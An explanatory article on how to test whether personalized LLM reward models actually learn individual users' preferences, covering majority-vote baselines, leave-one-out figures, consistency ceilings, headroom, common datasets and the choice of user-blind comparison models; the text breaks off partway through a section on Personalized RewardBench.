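# Testing whether a personalized reward model has learned individual preferences: baselines and metrics

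## What personalized reward models predict and how benchmarks score them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate response and outputs a score for how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models (LLMs) train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use it in place of the humans, who are too slow and expensive to consult on every output. A personalized reward model predicts how much a particular user would like a response, so it can rank the same two responses in opposite orders for different users. Researchers build such models because people differ over what makes a good answer, including its length, tone, and politics. But people agree on many pairs, and a model that has no information about the user predicts their choices on those pairs just as well. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the model has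 learned anything about individuals.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is a clear early example of how developers use a reward model in training. The researchers hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and trained a reward model to predict the picks. They then trained a summarizing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a higher reward, using the reward model's score as the reward. A penalty kept the summarizer close to its starting point so that it would not produce text unlike anything the reward model had seen. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

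A reward model can also choose among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, an LLM writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest.

### The Bradley-Terry formula, with and without a user

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the response a person chose, y⁻ for the one they rejected, and r(x, y) for the score. The probability of the choice is

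P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log P.

A user-blind reward model receives no information about the user, so it ranks the same two responses identically for everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 users choose response A over response B. The training loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.7, which means A leads by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. The model then ranks A first for everyone, including the 30 users who chose B. If users split evenly, the lead is zero. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic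 Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, illustrate the even split with one user who likes formal responses and another who likes casual ones. The model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

Personalization adds the user, u, as a third input. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u), and the formula becomes

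P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x, u) = σ( r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u) ).

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) states the task more formally. Each user has a hidden function that assigns a value to every response. Researchers observe only which of two responses the user values more, and have to approximate the function from a small set of that user's choices, often 5 to 15 pairs.

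Adding information about the user as a third input makes a ranking personal only if it changes how the model compares two responses. If the score is r(x, y) + b(u), where b(u) depends only on the user, then b(u) cancels in the difference between the two responses' scores. A model can also learn to give the user information almost no weight, and training does little to prevent this if most pairs in the data have the same preferred response for every user.

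Whatever the model receives about a user is its user context. It comes in four main forms:

- An identifier: in one method that Dong and colleagues test, the user's ID goes in front of the prompt, and the model learns during training what each ID implies.
- A learned user vector: the model represents each user as a list of numbers, which in the approach that Lee and colleagues extend are weights on a shared set of scoring functions, one of which might reward conciseness and another formality.
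- Past choices in the prompt: the system looks up comparisons the user made earlier, and an LLM reads them before it predicts the next choice.
- A written persona or profile: a text describes the user, either in the user's own words or, as in Ryan and colleagues' SynthesizeMe method, in words that an LLM composes from the user's past choices.

One can also train a separate reward model on each person's choices alone. This needs no user context, but it needs a lot of data per person.

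### Held-out pairwise accuracy

Nearly all benchmarks in this area report the same number. The evaluator holds back some of the users' choices from training, asks the model to score both responses in each held-back pair, and counts how often the response that the user chose gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of test pairs with r(x, y⁺, u) > r(x, y⁻, u)) / (number of test pairs).

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Some reward models are LLMs that name the better response without scoring either one. For these, the evaluator checks whether the named response is the one the user preferred, usually after shuffling the order of the two, because such models tend to favor one position.

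This calculation does not require the model to use u, so it can also measure a user-blind model's accuracy on the same test and scale.

The interpretation of a score also depends on which users are in the test. Known users are people whose other choices were in the training data, and the model is tested on new pairs from them. New users are absent from the training data, so the model gets a handful of their choices, or a profile, at test time. A user identifier works only for known users, since an ID that never occurred in training carries no information. Dong and colleagues had this problem with their fine-tuned models, so for new users they either used the model of the most similar known user or trained briefly on the new user's data. Lee and colleagues report results for known users, new users and the average of the two. The average should be read with some caution, because a model that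 does well only on known users can still raise it.

Results for new users also depend heavily on how much of their data the model sees. Dong and colleagues gave their models 30, 100 or 300 pairs per simulated new user, and the best method came close to the accuracy of individual models trained on each user's full data. Real people supply much less data. In the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues assembled, the median user has 7 pairs in one source and 22 in the other.

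When several users have judged the same pair, the evaluator must also choose whether to hold out the whole pair or only some users' verdicts on it. If the training data contain Ben's and Carla's verdicts on a pair, a model can use them to make a good guess at Ana's. To test how well the model predicts verdicts on new pairs, the evaluator has to keep everyone's verdicts on the test pairs out of training.

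### The datasets that recur

Seven datasets are used repeatedly. For testing personalization, it is most useful to know whether several users in a dataset judged the same pair of responses, because the evaluator can then see who disagreed with whom. If each user judged only responses to their own prompts, the evaluator has to infer disagreement from other information.

The Reddit TL;DR dataset from Stiennon and colleagues contains 64,832 comparisons of summaries by hired labelers. Dong and colleagues treat the five most active labelers as five users. The dataset is a slightly odd choice for studying individual taste, because Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers to apply the researchers' own standard. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

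P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM simulate their users. In P-SOUPS, from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 picks the better response while following one of six written preferences. These form three opposed pairs (elementary-school level against PhD level, concise against very informative, friendly against unfriendly). In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) mix the scores of ten existing reward models in varying proportions and treat each mixture as a user, who can score all eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. Simulation makes it easy to get every user's verdict on every pair, but the users are less realistic. They never contradict themselves, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that theirs closely resemble people.

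For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then wrote their own prompts and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed LLMs and vote for the better answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released about 30,000 of these conversations with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted over 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena*. Most visitors contribute very little data. Ryan and colleagues started with 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and kept 131, after requiring at least five comparisons per user and removing prompts and pairs that looked unsuitable for personalization. These users and 723 from PRISM make up their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench.

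The Community Alignment dataset, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has both real users and shared pairs. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people chose among the same responses. The researchers also prompted the LLM that wrote the responses to represent diverse values, so that annotators would have something to disagree about.

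*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) took questions from the StackExchange forums and used each asker's earlier questions as a profile. An LLM then used the description the asker wrote under the question to list the points a good answer should cover. Nobody in the dataset compares two responses, so *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM write a pair for each of 2,830 questions, with one response that follows the asker's points and one that deliberately avoids them. It counted the first as the asker's choice. In the *P-GenRM* (2026) evaluation, which doesn't use pairs, six LLMs answer the questions, and a reward model does well if it ranks the six LLMs in the right order.

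| Dataset | Users | Source of the labels | Several users per pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | Hired labelers | Yes |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | GPT-4 with a written preference | Yes |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | Weighted mixes of reward models | Yes, on every pair |
| PRISM | Real | Participants, on their own prompts | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | Visitors, on their own prompts | No |
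| Community Alignment | Real | Paid annotators | Yes, for 2,582 prompts |
| LaMP-QA | Real | Requirements taken from the asker's text | No, one asker per question |

Ma and colleagues' results show that a reward model can score above chance on such a test without seeing the user's profile. They leave the profile out of the model's input by default because standard reward models aren't trained to interpret one. The best model still picked the designated response 75.94% of the time in one of the three subject areas. They attribute such above-chance scores to a partial overlap between what the individual asked for and what people like in general.

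### Two users and two pairs

An example shows where that overlap comes from. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask why the sky is blue. Given an accurate explanation and one that wrongly claims the sky reflects the sea, both choose the accurate one. Given two accurate explanations, one two sentences long and the other a full page, Ana chooses the short one and Ben the long one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same contrast between concise and detailed explanations and argues that it reflects a legitimate difference in what helps each person, not a disagreement about quality.

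An evaluator can score two models on these four choices. The user-blind model gives the accurate explanation 2 points and the wrong one −1 for both Ana and Ben, so it gets both of their choices right. A personalized model may assign somewhat different numbers, but it also ranks the accurate explanation first for both users and gets both choices right. Accuracy on this pair therefore does not distinguish the two models, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

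The user-blind model has to rank the short and long explanations the same way for Ana and Ben, so it predicts only one of their two choices correctly, Ana's if it favors short answers or Ben's if it favors long ones. The personalized model can predict both correctly. Over all four choices, the user-blind model scores 75% and the personalized model can score 100%.

Real test sets often contain far more agreement than this. Suppose a test has nine pairs that contrast an accurate response with a wrong one, and one pair that contrasts a short response with a long one. The two users make 20 choices, and the user-blind model predicts 19 of them correctly. This 95% is the test's majority baseline, the accuracy of predicting the more popular response for everyone. A model that distinguishes Ana from Ben can improve on it by at most five percentage points.

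The evaluator also needs to know which explanation, short or long, each user prefers. With only Ana's preference, a model that ignores who the user is but happens to favor short answers scores 100% on the pair the users disagree about.

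## Computing what a model that ignores the user can score

If several users judged each pair in a test, an evaluator can find the best possible score for a user-blind model by counting votes, without training anything. A personalized model's accuracy alone shows that it used information about the user only if it beats that score. The evaluator can also use how often people repeat their own choices to calculate the highest accuracy any model can reach.

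### The majority baseline

If a share p of users choose response A over response B, a model that ignores the user predicts a share p of the choices correctly by ranking A first, or 1 − p by ranking B first. Its accuracy on the pair therefore can't exceed max(p, 1 − p). Randomizing doesn't raise this limit. A model that ranks A first with probability q scores qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) on average, which is a weighted average of p and 1 − p and so can't exceed the larger of the two.

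Over a test set of N pairs, the limit is the average of the limits on the individual pairs:

majority baseline = (1/N) · Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

If some pairs have more votes than others, each pair should count in proportion to its votes, so that the baseline and the model's accuracy cover the same choices.

Suppose five users each judge the same 1,000 pairs, making 5,000 choices in total. They all agree on 700 pairs, split 4–1 on 200 and split 3–2 on 100. Predicting the more popular response for everyone gets 100% of the choices right on the unanimous pairs, 80% on the 4–1 pairs and 60% on the 3–2 pairs.

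| Split | Pairs | Choices | Correct, all five votes counted | Correct, user's own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 700 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 4–1 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 3–2 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,600 (92%) | 4,450 (89%) |

The majority baseline is 92%. A model that scores 93% on these 5,000 choices must have ranked some pairs differently for different users. A model that scores 85% may or may not have, so the evaluator needs other tests to find out.

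### Leaving out the user's own vote

The last column of the table instead shows how well the other users' votes predict a given user's choice. Suppose Ana is one of the five users. If the evaluator predicts her choice from the majority of all five votes, her own vote is included, so the prediction already contains part of the answer. On a 3–2 pair, removing the vote of any user in the majority leaves a 2–2 tie.

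To remove this effect, the evaluator predicts each user's choice from the other four votes and scores a tie as half a correct answer. Scores on unanimous pairs don't change. On a 4–1 pair, the other votes are 3–1 for each majority user's choice and 4–0 against the dissenter's, so the prediction is still right for four of the five users. On a 3–2 pair, the other votes are tied 2–2 for each majority user, which earns half a point, and are 3–1 against each dissenter's choice, which earns nothing. The score on a 3–2 pair is therefore 1.5 out of 5, or 30%, and the total falls from 92% to 89%.

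The difference is larger when users are less predictable. If five users flip a coin for every pair, nobody can predict their votes with better than 50% accuracy, but the votes still produce majorities by chance. They split 5–0 on about 6% of pairs, 4–1 on 31% and 3–2 on 63%, which gives a majority baseline of 69%. Leaving out each user's own vote lowers it to exactly 50%. The distortion also grows as the number of voters falls. With two coin-flipping users per pair the majority baseline is 75%, and with one it is 100%, because the "majority" is that user's own answer. The majority baseline is therefore useless for a dataset like PRISM, which has one user per pair.

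The leave-one-out figure tends to be too low, because four votes sometimes favor the response that is less popular among all users. If the five users are a sample from a larger group, the expected accuracy of the best user-blind model lies between the expected values of the two figures. If they are the only users of interest, 92% is exactly the highest accuracy a user-blind model can reach on their recorded choices. It's best to report both figures.

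With three voters, the majority baseline and the leave-one-out figure can differ widely. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of long research reports, each judged by three experts, who were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If the remaining pairs split 2–1, the majority baseline is 86% and the leave-one-out figure is 72%. The researchers instead use the rate at which two experts agree, 71.4%, as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their model scored 65.68%, so they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

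That bound is probably too low. The agreement rate measures how well one expert's vote predicts another's, and with three voters it equals the leave-one-out figure, apart from small differences in averaging. A model that ignores the user could exceed it by learning what most experts prefer, and a personalized model could score higher than that by learning which experts tend to dissent. The experts also agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life, so a single baseline for the whole test would hide differences between topics.

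### The consistency ceiling

A personalized model can't reach 100% on real users either, because people sometimes choose differently when they see the same pair again. The consistency ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach given this inconsistency.

Suppose a user has a true preference on every pair but picks the other response with probability e, independently each time. A predictor that knew all the true preferences would be right whenever the user didn't err, so the ceiling is 1 − e. The evaluator can't observe e directly but can ask the user to judge the same pairs twice. The two choices match if both are correct or both are errors:

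repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning for two annotators who label one item with independent errors: they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Writing R for repeat agreement and solving for 1 − e gives

consistency ceiling = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

If users repeat 82% of their choices (R = 0.82), 2R − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and the ceiling is 90%. The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because an error in either of two choices can lower that agreement, while a perfect predictor is compared with only one choice.

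The formula assumes that users err equally often on every pair, which isn't realistic, since users are less consistent when the two options are close. Suppose users always repeat their choice on half the pairs and flip a coin on the other half. They repeat 75% of their choices overall, and the true ceiling is also 75% (100% on one half, 50% on the other), but the formula gives 85%. When error rates vary, the true ceiling lies between the repeat agreement and the formula's result, so 82% agreement means a ceiling between 82% and 90%. Users who remember their earlier answers may also repeat them, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is.

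Recommender system researchers have studied this limit for longer and call it the "magic barrier". *Understand your Users* (2025) describes it as the point where noise in users' ratings prevents any further gain in accuracy. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compared three recommenders using repeated ratings of the same items by the same users, and found that the recommenders' ranking could change from one round of ratings to the next. Similarly, a small difference between reward models that score close to the ceiling might disappear if the users labeled the test again.

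### Headroom

Headroom, the consistency ceiling minus the majority baseline, is the most that personalization could add to accuracy. Both numbers have to be computed on the same users and pairs. Combining the 90% ceiling with the 92% baseline from the 1,000 pairs, for example, gives a headroom of −2 points, which is impossible.

The votes show that the two numbers are inconsistent. Five users form ten twosomes, of which 4 disagree on a 4–1 pair and 6 disagree on a 3–2 pair. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, two randomly chosen users disagree 14% of the time. But users who repeat 82% of their choices disagree with themselves 18% of the time. People shouldn't disagree with themselves more often than with each other, so the users in the example must be more consistent. If they repeat 90.5% of their choices, e is 5% and the ceiling is 95%, which leaves headroom of 3 points over the ordinary majority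 baseline, or 6 points over the leave-one-out figure.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a theorem. For any pair,

D(different users) − D(same user) = τ / 2.

Here D is the probability that two choices disagree, and τ measures how much users' lasting preferences differ. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, τ is the variance across users of each user's average choice over many repetitions. If half the users always choose A and half always choose B, two users disagree 50% of the time, nobody disagrees with themselves, and τ is 1. If everyone flips a coin, both probabilities are 50% and τ is 0. The votes are split evenly in both cases, but the headroom is 50 points in the first and zero in the second.

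An evaluator therefore can't calculate headroom from one round of anonymous votes, however many there are. Saravanan and colleagues add that some users may have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer. Evaluators can detect those cases only by offering a "no preference" option. In a simulation, the researchers gave three kinds of pairs identical vote shares and tested rules for deciding whether to personalize, treat the disagreement as noise or ask users for more information. A rule that used only the votes did about as well as chance. One that also used repeated choices and a "no preference" option reliably identified all three kinds. The researchers constructed the data to match their proofs, so the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how common each kind of pair is among real people.

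### How often people repeat their choices

Few studies measure how often people make the same choice when they compare the same two LLM responses again. The most direct measurement is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people prefer responses that draw on their personal information. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

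By the formula, 68% agreement implies a ceiling of 80%, well below 90%. There are reasons not to rely on this figure too heavily:

- The sample is small. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for repeat agreement runs from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a ceiling between 69% and 88%.
- Participants could also answer "about the same". Someone who preferred A at first and had no preference three days later counted as inconsistent, though in a forced choice they might have picked A again.
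- The researchers selected pairs in which personal information made a large difference to the response. People may be more or less consistent on ordinary pairs.

Even so, the study shows why it matters to distinguish repeat agreement from the ceiling. The researchers' own reward model predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences. The formula puts the limit as high as 85%, so the model could be 12 points short. If the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences were taken as the limit instead, the model would seem almost perfect.

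*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports further signs of inconsistency in PRISM. In 136 of the 683 cases where the same participant rated identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers suspect that people often have no real preference about such generic content, and argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalizing a model to them.

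These figures don't translate into a ceiling for pairwise accuracy. A participant who rates every response 20 points higher in the afternoon still ranks them in the same order, but a 5-point change in one rating can reverse a close pair. Ghafouri and colleagues say they chose their datasets partly because more widely used ones rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person.

Collecting repeats needn't add much work. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what different people want a robot to do, picks 20 of its 1,800 scenarios at random and has every participant answer them twice. It gives more weight to participants whose answers are stable, which reduces noise but also makes the result less representative of people who are unsure what they want. For a reward model test, about 550 repeated choices would be enough to estimate a ceiling near 90% to within two points, if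 the choices are independent and the formula's assumptions hold.

Some published upper bounds don't measure human consistency. Ma and colleagues gave an LLM, Gemini-3-Flash, the points each asker wanted covered and had it pick between the two responses. It chose the designated response 98% to 99% of the time, depending on the subject area, compared with 75.94% for the best reward model. They conclude that the reward models' errors come from failing to infer what the user wants, not from noise in the data. But an LLM wrote the designated response to follow those same points, so the result mainly shows that the two responses differ as intended. It doesn't show how often the asker would choose that response, or would choose it again if asked a second time. The gap of over 20 points also isn't headroom in the sense used here, because each question has only one asker and therefore no other votes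 for computing a majority baseline.

### Headroom and gains on three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR and then tested whether it predicted how much personalization helped. Each of their PersonalLLM users was a single existing reward model, not a mixture. For each user, the researchers calculated how often the majority vote matched that user's choices.

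| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6, simulated | 8, simulated | 5, real |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | 0.51–0.59 | 0.33–0.93 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Consistency | Perfect | Perfect | Unknown |

The majority baseline is the average over users, so for P-SOUPS it lies between 51% and 59%. The ceiling for simulated users is 100%, which leaves 41 to 49 points of headroom. PersonalLLM has a wide range because one of its users usually disagrees with the rest. All eight of its users agree on 13% of pairs, one or two dissent on 71%, and three or four dissent on 16%. These shares give an estimated baseline of 74% to 85% and headroom of 15 to 26 points.

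TL;DR is harder to assess because nobody measured how consistent the labelers were. Dong and colleagues assume that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, by analogy with Cronbach's alpha, a reliability statistic for questionnaires with a desirable range of 0.7 to 0.9. The analogy is a rough guide at best, since alpha doesn't measure how often people repeat their choices. If 0.9 is the ceiling on accuracy, the headroom is 3 to 9 points. If 0.9 is instead the rate at which labelers repeat their choices, the ceiling is about 95% and the headroom is 8 to 14 points.

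The TL;DR baseline also counts each labeler's own vote. If all five labelers had judged every pair, the published shares would give a majority baseline of 85%, which is within the reported range. Leaving out the labeler's own vote would lower it to 77%. With so few voters, this 8-point correction is as large as the estimated headroom.

Dong and colleagues then compared eight methods, two of which ignore the user. Most were built on LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023. The table shows average accuracy on known users after training on the largest training set for each dataset.

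| Method | Information about the user | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | None | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Global reward model | None | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Retrieval | Three similar past choices in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Conditional | User ID in front of the prompt | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Group Preference Optimization | A few past choices, read by an added network | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
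| Variational Preference Learning | Vector inferred from past choices | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Individual | Separate model for each user | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Personalized RM | Learned user vector | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The global reward model is a user-blind model trained on everyone's pooled choices. Personalized RM, the best method on all three datasets, also learns from everyone, but its training objective combines a term for the particular user with a term for users in general. It beats the global model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR, and the datasets rank in the same order by headroom. The individual models' differences from the global model, at 31, 12 and −2 points, also follow this ranking.

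Three datasets are weak evidence of a trend, and both large gains come from simulated users. Headroom also doesn't guarantee a gain. Putting the user's ID before the prompt added one of the more than 40 points available on P-SOUPS and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. The retrieval method was close to random guessing on all three, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the small model's difficulty in learning from examples in its prompt. The amount of training data also mattered, since Personalized RM reached only 0.55 on P-SOUPS with 1,000 training examples and needed 10,000 to reach 0.83.

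Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that differences between methods could reach 36% when users strongly disagree. They don't say which methods they mean, but the number matches the difference on P-SOUPS between Personalized RM (0.86) and the conditional model (0.50). If that is the comparison, 36 percentage points separate two methods that both receive the user's identity. The gain from personalizing a user-blind model is a different quantity, though it is almost the same size here (37 points) because the conditional model learned nothing useful from the IDs. The 36-point difference also shouldn't be taken as an estimate of what personalization would add for real users, because the simulated users in P-SOUPS follow deliberately opposed instructions.

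Comparing the scores with the majority baselines is a stricter test than comparing the methods with each other. Personalized RM scored 0.86 on P-SOUPS, where no user-blind model could exceed 0.59, and 0.88 on PersonalLLM, where the limit is at most 0.85. As long as the test pairs resemble the rest of the data, the model must have ranked responses differently for different users on both datasets. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, it scored 0.68, well below the 0.81 to 0.87 that the majority vote achieves. A user-blind model could in principle score higher there than any of the eight methods, and Personalized RM's 4-point lead over the global model may come from better predicting what all five labelers like.

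## Choosing the non-personalized models to compare against

When a dataset has only one user per pair, or a personalized model scores below the majority baseline, an evaluator has to compare the model with actual user-blind models. Four are worth including, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A length or format rule, such as always choosing the longer response.
- An off-the-shelf reward model, which its developers trained on other data.
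- A global reward model with the same training data and the same backbone (the pre-trained LLM that researchers turn into a reward model) as the personalized model.
- The personalized architecture, retrained with its user context left empty.

The stronger comparisons have more in common with the personalized model, so they leave fewer explanations for a difference in accuracy. A lead over an off-the-shelf model splits into three parts:

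personalized − off-the-shelf = (global − off-the-shelf) + (empty-context − global) + (personalized − empty-context).

The global model's lead over the off-the-shelf model measures adaptation to the dataset. The difference between the empty-context and global models measures the effect of the architecture and training method. Only the personalized model's lead over the empty-context model comes from giving it user context.

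### Length and format rules

People often prefer longer or more detailed responses, so a very simple rule can score well above 50%. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a good example, with 8,298 pairs of responses to questions from 200 fictional users, each described by a written persona. Nine human evaluators read the persona and picked the response that was most helpful and suited it best. In the easy pairs, the other response is more generic or doesn't fit the persona. In the medium and hard pairs, the responses are similar in quality, and the evaluators agreed less often on the hard ones.

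The researchers also ran the responses through a reward model that scores five qualities separately, including verbosity. Choosing the response it rated more verbose was correct on 84% of the easy pairs for questions written around a persona. The same model's ordinary score was correct on 76.8% of these pairs, and only one of the seven reward models in the study clearly did better than 84%.

The verbosity rule is less accurate on medium pairs (70%) and hard pairs (61%). GPT-4.1, which saw the persona and had the highest overall accuracy, scored 90.6%, 76.5% and 69.1% on the three levels. Overall, the rule gets about 72% right and GPT-4.1 gets 80%. Responses written for a particular person naturally contain more detail, so the evaluators may have had good reasons for their choices, but a model can detect that detail without reading the persona.

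An evaluator can also fit a rule to the data. In Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench, the LLM-written responses were limited to 100 words, which makes length less informative. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize the designated response from style alone, one using the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and another using features such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers were 61% to 65% accurate on held-out users, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably identify the designated response.

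That accuracy is still well above chance, and higher than that of one of the trained reward models. It may understate how much style reveals. If the classifiers labeled responses one at a time, 65% accuracy would correspond to about 71% on pairs, assuming independent and normally distributed scores.

Better evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from a test in which an LLM paraphrased every response. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so these models don't seem to depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing can leave the amount of detail unchanged, so the models could still depend on that. Also, three of the six models had accuracies before paraphrasing that differ by five to seven points from their main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

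### Off-the-shelf and global reward models

A personalized reward model trained on a dataset can beat an off-the-shelf one without distinguishing between users, because only the personalized model has had a chance to learn what those users have in common. On PersonalLLM, for example, Variational Preference Learning beat Dong and colleagues' pre-trained reward model by 12 points but only tied their global model, so adaptation to the dataset could explain the whole lead.

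A training experiment by Tao and colleagues raises the same problem. They had GPT-4o-mini answer questions with and without a persona, then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the persona-based one. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the questions written around a persona.

| Training | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
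| None | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| General helpfulness data | 33.6% | 61.6% | 54.7% |
| General data plus 10,000 persona pairs | 85.9% | 68.3% | 57.1% |

Training on the persona pairs added 52 points on the easy test pairs but only 2 on the hard ones. The easy pairs often contrast a personalized response with a generic one, as the training pairs do, so a model could learn to recognize persona-based writing without checking whether it suits the given persona. The 33.6% score also suggests that the two kinds of response differ visibly, because a model scores that far below chance only if it consistently prefers the wrong kind. An evaluator would need to test the trained model without the persona to see how much of the gain depends on it.

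*PersRM-R1* (2025) attributes existing reward models' poor performance on personalized tasks partly to their training data, which typically focus on mathematics or common-sense reasoning. That may well be right, but models trained on such data would be at a disadvantage on an unfamiliar task even if every user had the same preferences.

A global reward model removes this advantage if the comparison is fair. Lee and colleagues include one, along with a much weaker reference that uses a pre-trained LLM's average log-probability per token as the reward:

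r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This measures how predictable the text is, and involves no training on preferences. The personalized model in their comparison sees some of each known user's choices as context, so they add those same choices to the other models' training data. Otherwise the personalized model would have more data as well as information about the user.

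The backbone matters just as much. When Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on two backbones, the one with 3 billion parameters scored 71.15% on lifestyle questions and the one with 8 billion scored 57.53%. That gap of almost 14 points is nearly twice the largest gain they got from adding user information to any model they trained. If a personalized model used one of these backbones and its global baseline used the other, we would learn very little about personalization from comparing them.

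*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares its method, PReF, with a global model, a single reward function trained on all users. PReF gives each user their own weights on a shared set of reward functions. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF improved on the global model by 10–15% in AUC-ROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A separate model for each user did poorly and needed 25 times as much data to match PReF. If the global model had the same backbone and data as PReF, adaptation to the dataset can't explain PReF's lead, though the difference in architecture still might.

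Other personalized methods can't replace a global model as a baseline, because they can do worse than a model that ignores the user. When *LoRe* (2025) tested several methods on PRISM with 643 known and 643 new users, who had fewer than four examples each on average, Variational Preference Learning and PAL struggled to stay competitive. PAL also scored between 49% and 51% in Ma and colleagues' main results, so a new method could beat it there by doing slightly better than chance.

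### The same architecture with an empty context

Personalized architectures often add layers or extra loss terms, which can help a model predict preferences that users share. To measure that effect, the researcher retrains the architecture on the same data but gives every user the same blank context, such as a shared ID, an empty profile or a constant vector. Retraining is necessary because removing the context only at test time gives the model an input it never saw in training, and it may do badly for that reason alone.

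Dong and colleagues didn't include a version of Personalized RM trained with an empty context. Adding one would help show whether Personalized RM's 4-point lead on TL;DR comes from the labelers' identities or from its training objective. Because the lead is small and accuracy can vary between runs, the researcher should train both versions several times with different random seeds.

If the personalized model beats the empty-context model, the context helped, but another user's list of past choices might have helped just as much. Such a list also shows which responses people in the dataset tend to pick.

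### Personalized RewardBench without the profile

Ma and colleagues' Personalized RewardBench is a different benchmark from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench. It has one pair for each of 2,830 people who asked questions in LaMP-QA: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and personal development, and 1,074 on society and culture. Each question comes with a rubric of about five points the asker wanted an answer to cover, and a profile of up to ten relevant earlier questions.

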